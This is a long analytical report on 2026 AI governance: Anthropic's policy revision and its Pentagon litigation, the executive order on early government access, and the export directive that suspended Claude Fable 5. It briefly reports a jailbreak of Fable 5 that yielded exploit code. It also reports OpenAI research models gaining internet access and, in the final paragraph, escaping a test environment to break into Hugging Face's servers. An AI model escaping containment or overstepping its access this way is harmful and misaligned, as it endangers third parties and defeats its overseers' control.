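The other evidence mostly suggests that Pentagon pressure did not cause the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, says he had been pushing for it for about a year. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are separate from the rules on when to pause development. Anthropic kept those limits and refused his terms within days, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* recounts. A company trying to appease the Pentagon would be unlikely to weaken an unrelated policy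 and then refuse what the Pentagon had asked for. Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, also cite an unnamed source who called the revision unrelated to the talks, though an anonymous denial is weak evidence.

Such coincidences are also fairly likely. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Almost any of those dates would have fallen close to some news about the Pentagon, because the company was constantly in dispute with the government that year.

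Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

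Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, it will lose its ability to do safety research and leave the lead to less careful companies. But falling behind would also hurt Anthropic's investors, who had put in $30 billion that same month. Safety and revenue were both reasons to drop the pause commitment, so we can't tell from the decision alone which mattered more. It would help to know whether investors had raised the commitment before they invested, or whether Anthropic kept other promises that cost it money and brought no commercial benefit.

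The way the old policy worked provides better evidence of commercial pressure. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, that declaring a model dangerous enough to cross a higher threshold could have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. Karnofsky wrote that he had felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgements. People inside laboratories rarely admit to commercial pressure on a safety finding, but this admission also supported his case for changing the policy.

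Williams and Freund were critical of the revision at first but became more positive. The old commitment was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The new version keeps all the safeguards already in place and adds regular public reports on risk. They still worry that the company will be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that it will largely be evaluating itself. The revision weakened a safety commitment, and competition was a stated reason. There is little evidence beyond the timing that the Pentagon caused it.

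### What sponsorship does to medical research

Single cases like these can't show how often funding changes a result, but medicine has enough studies to measure it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies paid for by the manufacturer with studies paid for by others. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues wrote it for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence.

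Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent studies to report that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). They were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.34, 1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies of a product found that it worked, the first ratio would imply that about 64% of the sponsored studies did. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less with their results.

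The sponsored studies did not look worse by the usual measures of quality, and they did somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that standard checks were missing the source of the bias. For example, a sponsor can compare its drug with a weak alternative or an unsuitable dose and still carry out each step of the trial properly. Selection could also explain some of the difference, if companies mostly pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed.

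The closest parallel in AI is a developer that pays for tests of its own model. The developer too can influence which tasks and comparison models the evaluator uses and what it publishes. The medical evidence is a good reason to expect some bias here, even when everyone involved is honest and the methods look sound. But the 27% figure should not be applied to AI, because AI evaluations vary a great deal and few outsiders can repeat them, whereas medical trials follow fairly standard designs and regulators inspect many of them.

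Military funding of AI labs is only weakly comparable to drug companies' funding of trials. A drug company profits when a trial makes its product look good. The Pentagon buys AI systems and may lose soldiers if they fail, so it has a reason to want accurate results about reliability. But it may see a model's refusal to carry out a request as a fault, even when the developer sees it as a safeguard.

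The review is also least informative about harms, the subject closest to AI safety. Only four papers compared how favourably sponsored and other studies reported harms, and the estimated ratio of 1.37 had a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored studies might therefore have been either much more likely or less likely than other studies to report harms favourably.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

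OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026, so military contracts may not always push laboratories to keep going. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. It now runs frontier training without live internet access and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

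By the time of the pauses, public records showed that OpenAI's prototype agreement with the Pentagon extended to June 2027, and the company had agreed to deploy models on classified networks. Military work therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a laboratory from pausing. The pauses are also evidence against a strong version of the claim about investors, since OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and had a strong financial reason to hurry.

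But the pauses totaled less than four weeks and affected models in development. The Pentagon could presumably keep using the models it already had, so it had little reason to object. A pause under Anthropic's old policy could have been much more expensive, because it would have lasted until the company had adequate safeguards, although the escape clause might have allowed the company to continue sooner if competitors went ahead without such safeguards.

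OpenAI may have paused because its staff thought the work was dangerous, because another incident would have brought lawsuits and new regulation, or for both reasons. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have paused for longer without its investors and contracts. A pause would be stronger evidence of independence if it delayed a model the Pentagon had requested by a certain date, but OpenAI has not said that either pause did this.

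## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of a funder pressing a frontier laboratory to change a safety decision. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company which contract term he wanted, set a deadline and named the penalty for refusing. Anthropic refused and sued, which put much of the private correspondence on the public record. Two federal courts have since issued conflicting rulings on whether the penalty was legal.

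### The negotiations and the deadline

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in August 2026, relying mostly on undisputed facts. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. Pentagon officials told Anthropic that it would have to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The Pentagon had not previously treated the restrictions as a security problem, and its counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

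Between 4 December and 4 March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, exchanged polite emails and draft contract language. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its red lines on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 15 January Amodei wrote that the limits were based on what Anthropic knew about how its models fail, and that the company did not mean to second-guess how the military runs its operations.

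Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they treat Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

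### The ban and the designation

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and a boycott that barred companies doing business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

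These orders went well beyond military uses of Claude. Under them, for example, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude could not have been a defence contractor, according to Lin's March ruling (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the boycott. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted.

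The formal justification came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated Monday, 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive Hegseth's full determination until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

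### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, each with its own procedure for court challenges. Congress wrote the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, out of concern in 2010 about attacks through a globalised technology industry. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. A company can challenge such a decision in a district court.

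The newer statute is 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the statute's list of risks is similar to the older statute's but ends with the words "otherwise manipulate". Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the newer statute. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls it "rarely used".

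Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Lin, the judge in the California case, has no power over the designation made under the 2018 law. The D.C. Circuit can't overrule Lin, because appeals from California go to the Ninth Circuit. So if Anthropic loses either case, the label remains and the government can keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. The California case is broader because it also covers Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott.

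| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March: measures suspended | 8 April: designation stays in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest position | Government expected to appeal | Request for a rehearing still pending on 20 November |

Lin's order of 26 March was a preliminary injunction, which suspends a measure while a case continues. Lin (2026) restored the position before Trump's post, and added that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could switch to other suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her reasoning that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude". Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained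 dozens of factual errors. The government appealed on 2 April, but both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the ruling in Washington.

On 8 April three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. They weighed the harm each side would suffer during the case, and left the designation's legality for later. MeriTalk reported that they considered a limited financial loss for one company less important than keeping judges from managing how the military obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict" (the war with Iran). Defence contractors therefore still could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts, although civilian agencies could use it again.

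### The agreements announced in May

The Pentagon found other suppliers while the court cases were still pending. Its classified-network agreements of 1 May were with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, Anthropic's three main American rivals. The other five mostly sell cloud computing, chips or open models.

Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* reports that Michael explained the change of approach that month. He said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would never again depend on any one model. The next laboratory to refuse a term will therefore have less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

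### Lin's finding of retaliation

On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, ruling without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected what it had said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

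The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew much of its evidence of motive from the government's own statements. When Hegseth announced the designation, he complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The record contained no evidence that anyone at the department had raised a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public.

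Government lawyers replied that the government would have acted on the contract refusal alone. Lin rejected this partly because they had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the supposed risk. She also noted that the department had accepted the same restrictions for two years.

Michael's email of 4 March could support a somewhat different explanation, that Hegseth used the designation as leverage to get a better contract. Lin accepted that officials would plausibly have made a quiet deal after punishing Anthropic in public, and thought this made retaliation more likely. Under either explanation, officials were pressuring a company they were still trying to hire, which doesn't fit a real fear of sabotage.

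Lin found other faults. She read § 3252 as covering covert attacks, but Anthropic had stated its position openly. The department's rules required its intelligence chief to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth never explained why milder measures would not work, and Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand. However, Lin rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

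Michael answered that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. No court had suspended the designation under the 2018 law, so he was right about that one. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

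### The appeals court's deference

At a D.C. Circuit hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, had already doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They also suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation.

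On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit majority ruled for the government. As CCIA recounts, it held that judges owe the department "more deference" on questions involving national security. It also read the 2018 law's words in their plainest sense, so that to "deny" is to decline to allow something and to "manipulate" is to operate or control something skilfully, with no bad motive needed. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so a supplier that openly refuses to allow certain uses could be a supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion.

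Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a certain threat once it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the department considers unreasonable.

The courts mostly agree about what Anthropic did. They differ over how far judges should trust the defence secretary, and over whether an honest refusal can count as a form of attack. The majority's reading could also affect companies that have reached agreements with the Pentagon. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over the safety controls on its classified service, whereas Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits. The Pentagon has accepted OpenAI's arrangement, but a later defence secretary who found those controls unreasonable could use the same law against OpenAI. A laboratory might then prefer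 safeguards that it can't enforce, which would be bad for safety.

CCIA, a technology trade association that joined TechNet (2026) and two other associations in a brief for Anthropic, calls the ruling a "troubling precedent" for contractors. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, takes the opposite view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agrees that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists more than a dozen briefs supporting Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supporting the government.

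On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

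Even if Anthropic wins both cases, the Pentagon might not use Claude again. BBC News reported in early October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Lin accepts that the department may choose its suppliers, so winning would restore only Anthropic's right to compete for the department's work.

### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon. It put the total at "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least ten times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon contract. These were the company's own forecasts, but the government offered no evidence against them.

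Anthropic could document much smaller losses from before the March injunction. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. Government lawyers pointed out that the company's revenue and valuation had since grown. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had protected Anthropic during that time. Nobody has published how much the narrower designation, which stayed in force, has cost the company.

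### Was discussion of AI safety chilled?

The public learns about many dangers of AI from the people who build it, so a government that punishes them for speaking could hide those dangers. Lin found that the measures threatened to do this. In one supporting brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would chill professional debate among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". In another, trade associations wrote that their members feared they could be treated the same way, without any findings or process. An industry source quoted by Washington Technology in April said contractors were afraid of losing work because of their past public positions.

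This is good evidence that people were worried, but it doesn't establish that they kept quiet. The people who described the fear mostly supported Anthropic, and Lin did not identify a researcher who withheld a finding or a laboratory that dropped a warning. The law did not require her to. The test is whether the government's conduct would deter a person "of ordinary firmness", and the government did not dispute that it would.

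There was also plenty of public criticism afterwards. Hundreds of Google employees signed a letter against classified military work in April, and Amodei continued to discuss the dispute in interviews. But people who chose to stay silent leave little evidence, so the effect may be larger than what is visible in the record. Comparing what each laboratory published about military uses before and after February 2026 would be a better test.

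In his memorandum, Michael counted Anthropic's public statements as part of the risk, so a laboratory that wants to keep both its limits and its contract might reasonably decide to argue in private. When the court asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, a government lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

### If one laboratory refuses, will another supply?

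Defenders of military work often argue that a refusal changes only who does the work. Hegseth made the same point when he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. The argument holds completely only if a replacement is available in time, works about as well and comes on terms no more restrictive than those the first laboratory wanted.

The Pentagon signed a replacement almost immediately. OpenAI had agreed to an expanded contract on 6 February, three weeks before the deadline, so the department already had an agreement to build on. Moving the work took much longer, with about seven months between the ban and the reported end of use. Some of the classified work had not moved when the 180 days ran out in September. Michael said that integrating a model into classified systems was harder than putting software on a public cloud.

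There is no public evidence that an operation failed or became less effective because Claude was unavailable. The military kept using it during the transition away from Claude, including in the war with Iran, so it may never have had a gap. The military had also said it had no interest in the two uses Anthropic ruled out. Its known losses are the cost of switching and access to Anthropic's later models.

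It is harder to tell whether the replacements are as good, because the Pentagon has not published a comparison. The government's interest in Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April for defensive cybersecurity, suggests that rivals could not replace everything Anthropic offered. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which was then defending its designation of Anthropic in court.

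The terms of the new agreements are only partly known. Outside experts doubt that Google's wording on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons binds the Pentagon, while OpenAI got a firmer limit on surveillance that uses purchased data. The Pentagon therefore seems to have accepted some limits, but looser ones than Anthropic offered.

This evidence mostly supports the substitution argument as it applies to supply. The pressure did not change Anthropic's safety decision, but the Pentagon got what it wanted by changing suppliers. That result depended on the other laboratories, because the Pentagon would have had much weaker alternatives if all four had refused together.

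### Did the refusal achieve anything?

A sceptic can argue that Anthropic's refusal did not work. The military has AI from eight companies on its classified networks, Anthropic has no part in how that AI is used, and the Pentagon now avoids depending on any single supplier. Anthropic might have had more influence if it had accepted OpenAI's wording and stayed. Anthropic's and the Pentagon's positions were apparently close, judging by Michael's email of 4 March and the surveillance clause that the Pentagon had given OpenAI two days earlier.

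That clause is also the best evidence that the refusal did affect rivals' contracts. The Pentagon agreed to it three days after breaking with Anthropic, and it concerns one of the two subjects they had disputed. Google's agreement mentions both. Contracts written under a policy against suppliers' limits are unlikely to have covered exactly these subjects for unrelated reasons. But OpenAI was also facing angry customers and staff, and Google's employees were campaigning on the same issues. The refusal probably helped to put both subjects into rivals' contracts, but it did not secure strong wording in Google's.

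The refusal had a clearer effect on what the public knows. OpenAI published some of its contract clauses to answer critics. In the California case, the government filed its entire administrative record on a public docket, including Michael's memorandum and the negotiating emails. Without the dispute, outsiders would probably have seen little of this.

Some of the disclosure happened independently of Anthropic. Hegseth's January memorandum had already announced the "any lawful use" rule, and The Intercept obtained the 2025 contracts through its own lawsuit. The classified-network agreements signed after the refusal are still mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell how many other suppliers kept a limit that binds the Pentagon.

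## Who should set the date of a model's release

Before 2026, American developers chose their own release dates. Government staff could test a model first under voluntary agreements with CAISI, but they had no formal say over when it came out. In April 2026, Anthropic chose to give Claude Mythos Preview, which was very good at finding flaws in software, only to selected government and technology partners. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the companies among them maintain critical infrastructure and could use the model to find and patch weaknesses.

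The government does not seem to have asked for this. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes a request made two months later as the first time officials had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. But Mythos changed how the White House approached AI. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took an "outsized" part in AI policy afterwards. On 30 June Anthropic said it had spent ten weeks working with the government on the approach behind that month's executive order, so that work would have begun in late April.

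### The 90-day draft

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. Officials called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with the most capable models before release. Participation would have been voluntary, and the text already ruled out licensing. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, phoned Trump that morning and reportedly relayed industry fears that voluntary review would become licensing in practice and give China the lead. Trump told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

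Trump's supporters disagreed about this. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing mandatory. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, highlights two changes. The revised order cut the government's maximum access period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted.

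### How Executive Order 14409 works

The review process covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyberspace, and a threshold on it.
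2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select these trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.
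5. The developer releases the model to everyone else, on a date that the order leaves open.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, although many summaries describe it as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does. Under the order, a developer could give the government 30 days and the partners another six weeks, so the public would wait more than ten weeks.

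Trump also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, concludes that developers keep control of the launch date. But the clause only stops officials from using the new process to claim compulsory powers. A separate clause preserves every power agencies already had by law, including control of exports. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic.

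### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the non-profit's later lawsuit for the government's records, puts the time allowed at 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

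The government did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely basis. That law allows the Commerce Department to notify a company privately, in an is-informed letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, citing a possible link to weapons of mass destruction. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreigner, and to models that no export rule had previously restricted.

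It also gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. The company worked out that officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had "jailbroken" Fable 5, meaning that they had prompted it in a way that got past its safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic did not think this justified a recall. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. If the result is right, the directive denied foreigners a capability they could already get from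 a Chinese company.

The jailbreak is an even weaker reason for suspending Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards to bypass, and Anthropic had already limited it to trusted partners. Commerce may have included it because the two products share an underlying model. The suspension took Mythos 5 away from the people who were using it to protect their systems.

### What changed before access returned

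On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a letter (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

The main change to the safeguards was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic said that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. The safeguards also block harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and within days some users were complaining that Fable 5 had become worse.

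According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, either Lutnick acted before hearing from his own department's testers, or he had evidence that neither he nor Anthropic has published.

Anthropic also announced commitments to give government agencies earlier access to its models and safeguards, warn them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and share its threat reports with them before publication. It promised to set up teams to work on "shared government priorities" and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

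Some of these promises could help officials catch the next jailbreak, but the promised staff and computing power go well beyond what was needed to fix this one. Anthropic presented the commitments as partly an extension of existing work and did not say that Commerce had demanded them. Still, a company whose best product is switched off is in a poor position to refuse such demands. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote publicly that the two weeks were spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean much more than closing a security gap.

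### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI spent about a month showing its GPT-5.6 models to the government before launch. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy then asked it to release the models first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies received the models on 26 June.

Officials worried that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to find weaknesses in software, according to DW. This concern applies to a whole class of models. Unlike in Anthropic's case, the published accounts of the request mention no jailbreak.

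OpenAI and the White House both described the arrangement as voluntary. The company wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. But Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer". When the limits ended, a White House official denied clearing the release, saying, "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official was right about the law, but Altman's memo describes permission in practice, at least for the first customers.

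The request is well documented, but it is harder to tell how freely OpenAI agreed to it. The Information reported that Altman told staff a limited preview was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. OpenAI complied but objected publicly, telling Cybersecurity Dive that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. No one has produced evidence of a threat, but Commerce had just taken a rival's models off the market, and someone at OpenAI very likely thought about that.

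| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who intervened | Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| Form | Binding export directive | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Reported ground | A jailbreak found by Amazon | General concern about cyber capabilities |
| Customers with access | None at first; selected US organisations got Mythos 5 on 26 June | About 20 companies |
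| End of restriction | 30 June, after 18 days | 9 July, after 13 days |

### The unpublished framework

Both interventions came before the agencies had finished the process that Trump ordered. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework had met its deadline, but the official would not describe its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

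The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies reviewed the framework at the White House. Fortune (2026) reported that they agreed to it. Gao (2026), writing in the Chinese business press in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, was less definite and reported that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting. Officials also told the companies that the government would not test open-weight models for now. Companies that were not there did not know the threshold, the models covered or the names of the trusted partners.

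Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It asked for the procedure, the participants and the legal authority, but not the classified benchmark. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also urged the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The two sides in the lawsuit reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

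On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that officials had to supply, which lists a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". As of 6 November the document's text was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding it.

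One of those reasons is the exemption for classified national security information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Someone may have classified the document later, or only part of it may be classified, though the government maintains that it can't separate out any part for release. The only record the government cited on legal authority was a draft of the executive order from 24 May. A truly voluntary programme may not need much more authority than that, but one that decides who can use a product probably does.

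The index confirms that the government took part in choosing customers. It lists 28 records, mostly emails to AI laboratories, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The first is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview began and more than a month before the agencies finished the framework. The last is dated 17 September, so the approvals did not end with GPT-5.6.

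### Do defenders need a head start?

The best argument for early access is that a model that can find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and defenders need time to fix them. If everyone gets the model on the same day, an attacker needs only one unpatched system. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept this argument and also warn that if a dangerous model arrives and the government has no orderly process, officials will improvise under pressure and probably overreach.

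Anthropic had made the same choice with Mythos Preview without being ordered to, which suggests that at least one developer thought the benefit was real. But a head start helps only if defenders use it, and no one has published a count of the flaws that OpenAI's 20 partners fixed during their 13 days. The White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse meant to coordinate such repairs, only on 14 July, five days after GPT-5.6's general release.

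Early access did not prevent the trouble with Fable 5 either. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers all examined its safeguards before launch. They and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours on this, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but Amazon's researchers still found a new jailbreak technique. Testing before release is worth doing, but someone also has to decide in advance how bad a later discovery must be before a model comes off the market. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on added capability.

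The exemption for open-weight models is hard to reconcile with this argument. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did within hours, but nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded. If an open model passed the threshold, defenders would need a head start even more. Officials may believe that no open model is close to the threshold, but they have not said so publicly.

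Models can also be dangerous before release. In July, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. A rule about release dates would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models.

### Would review become licensing?

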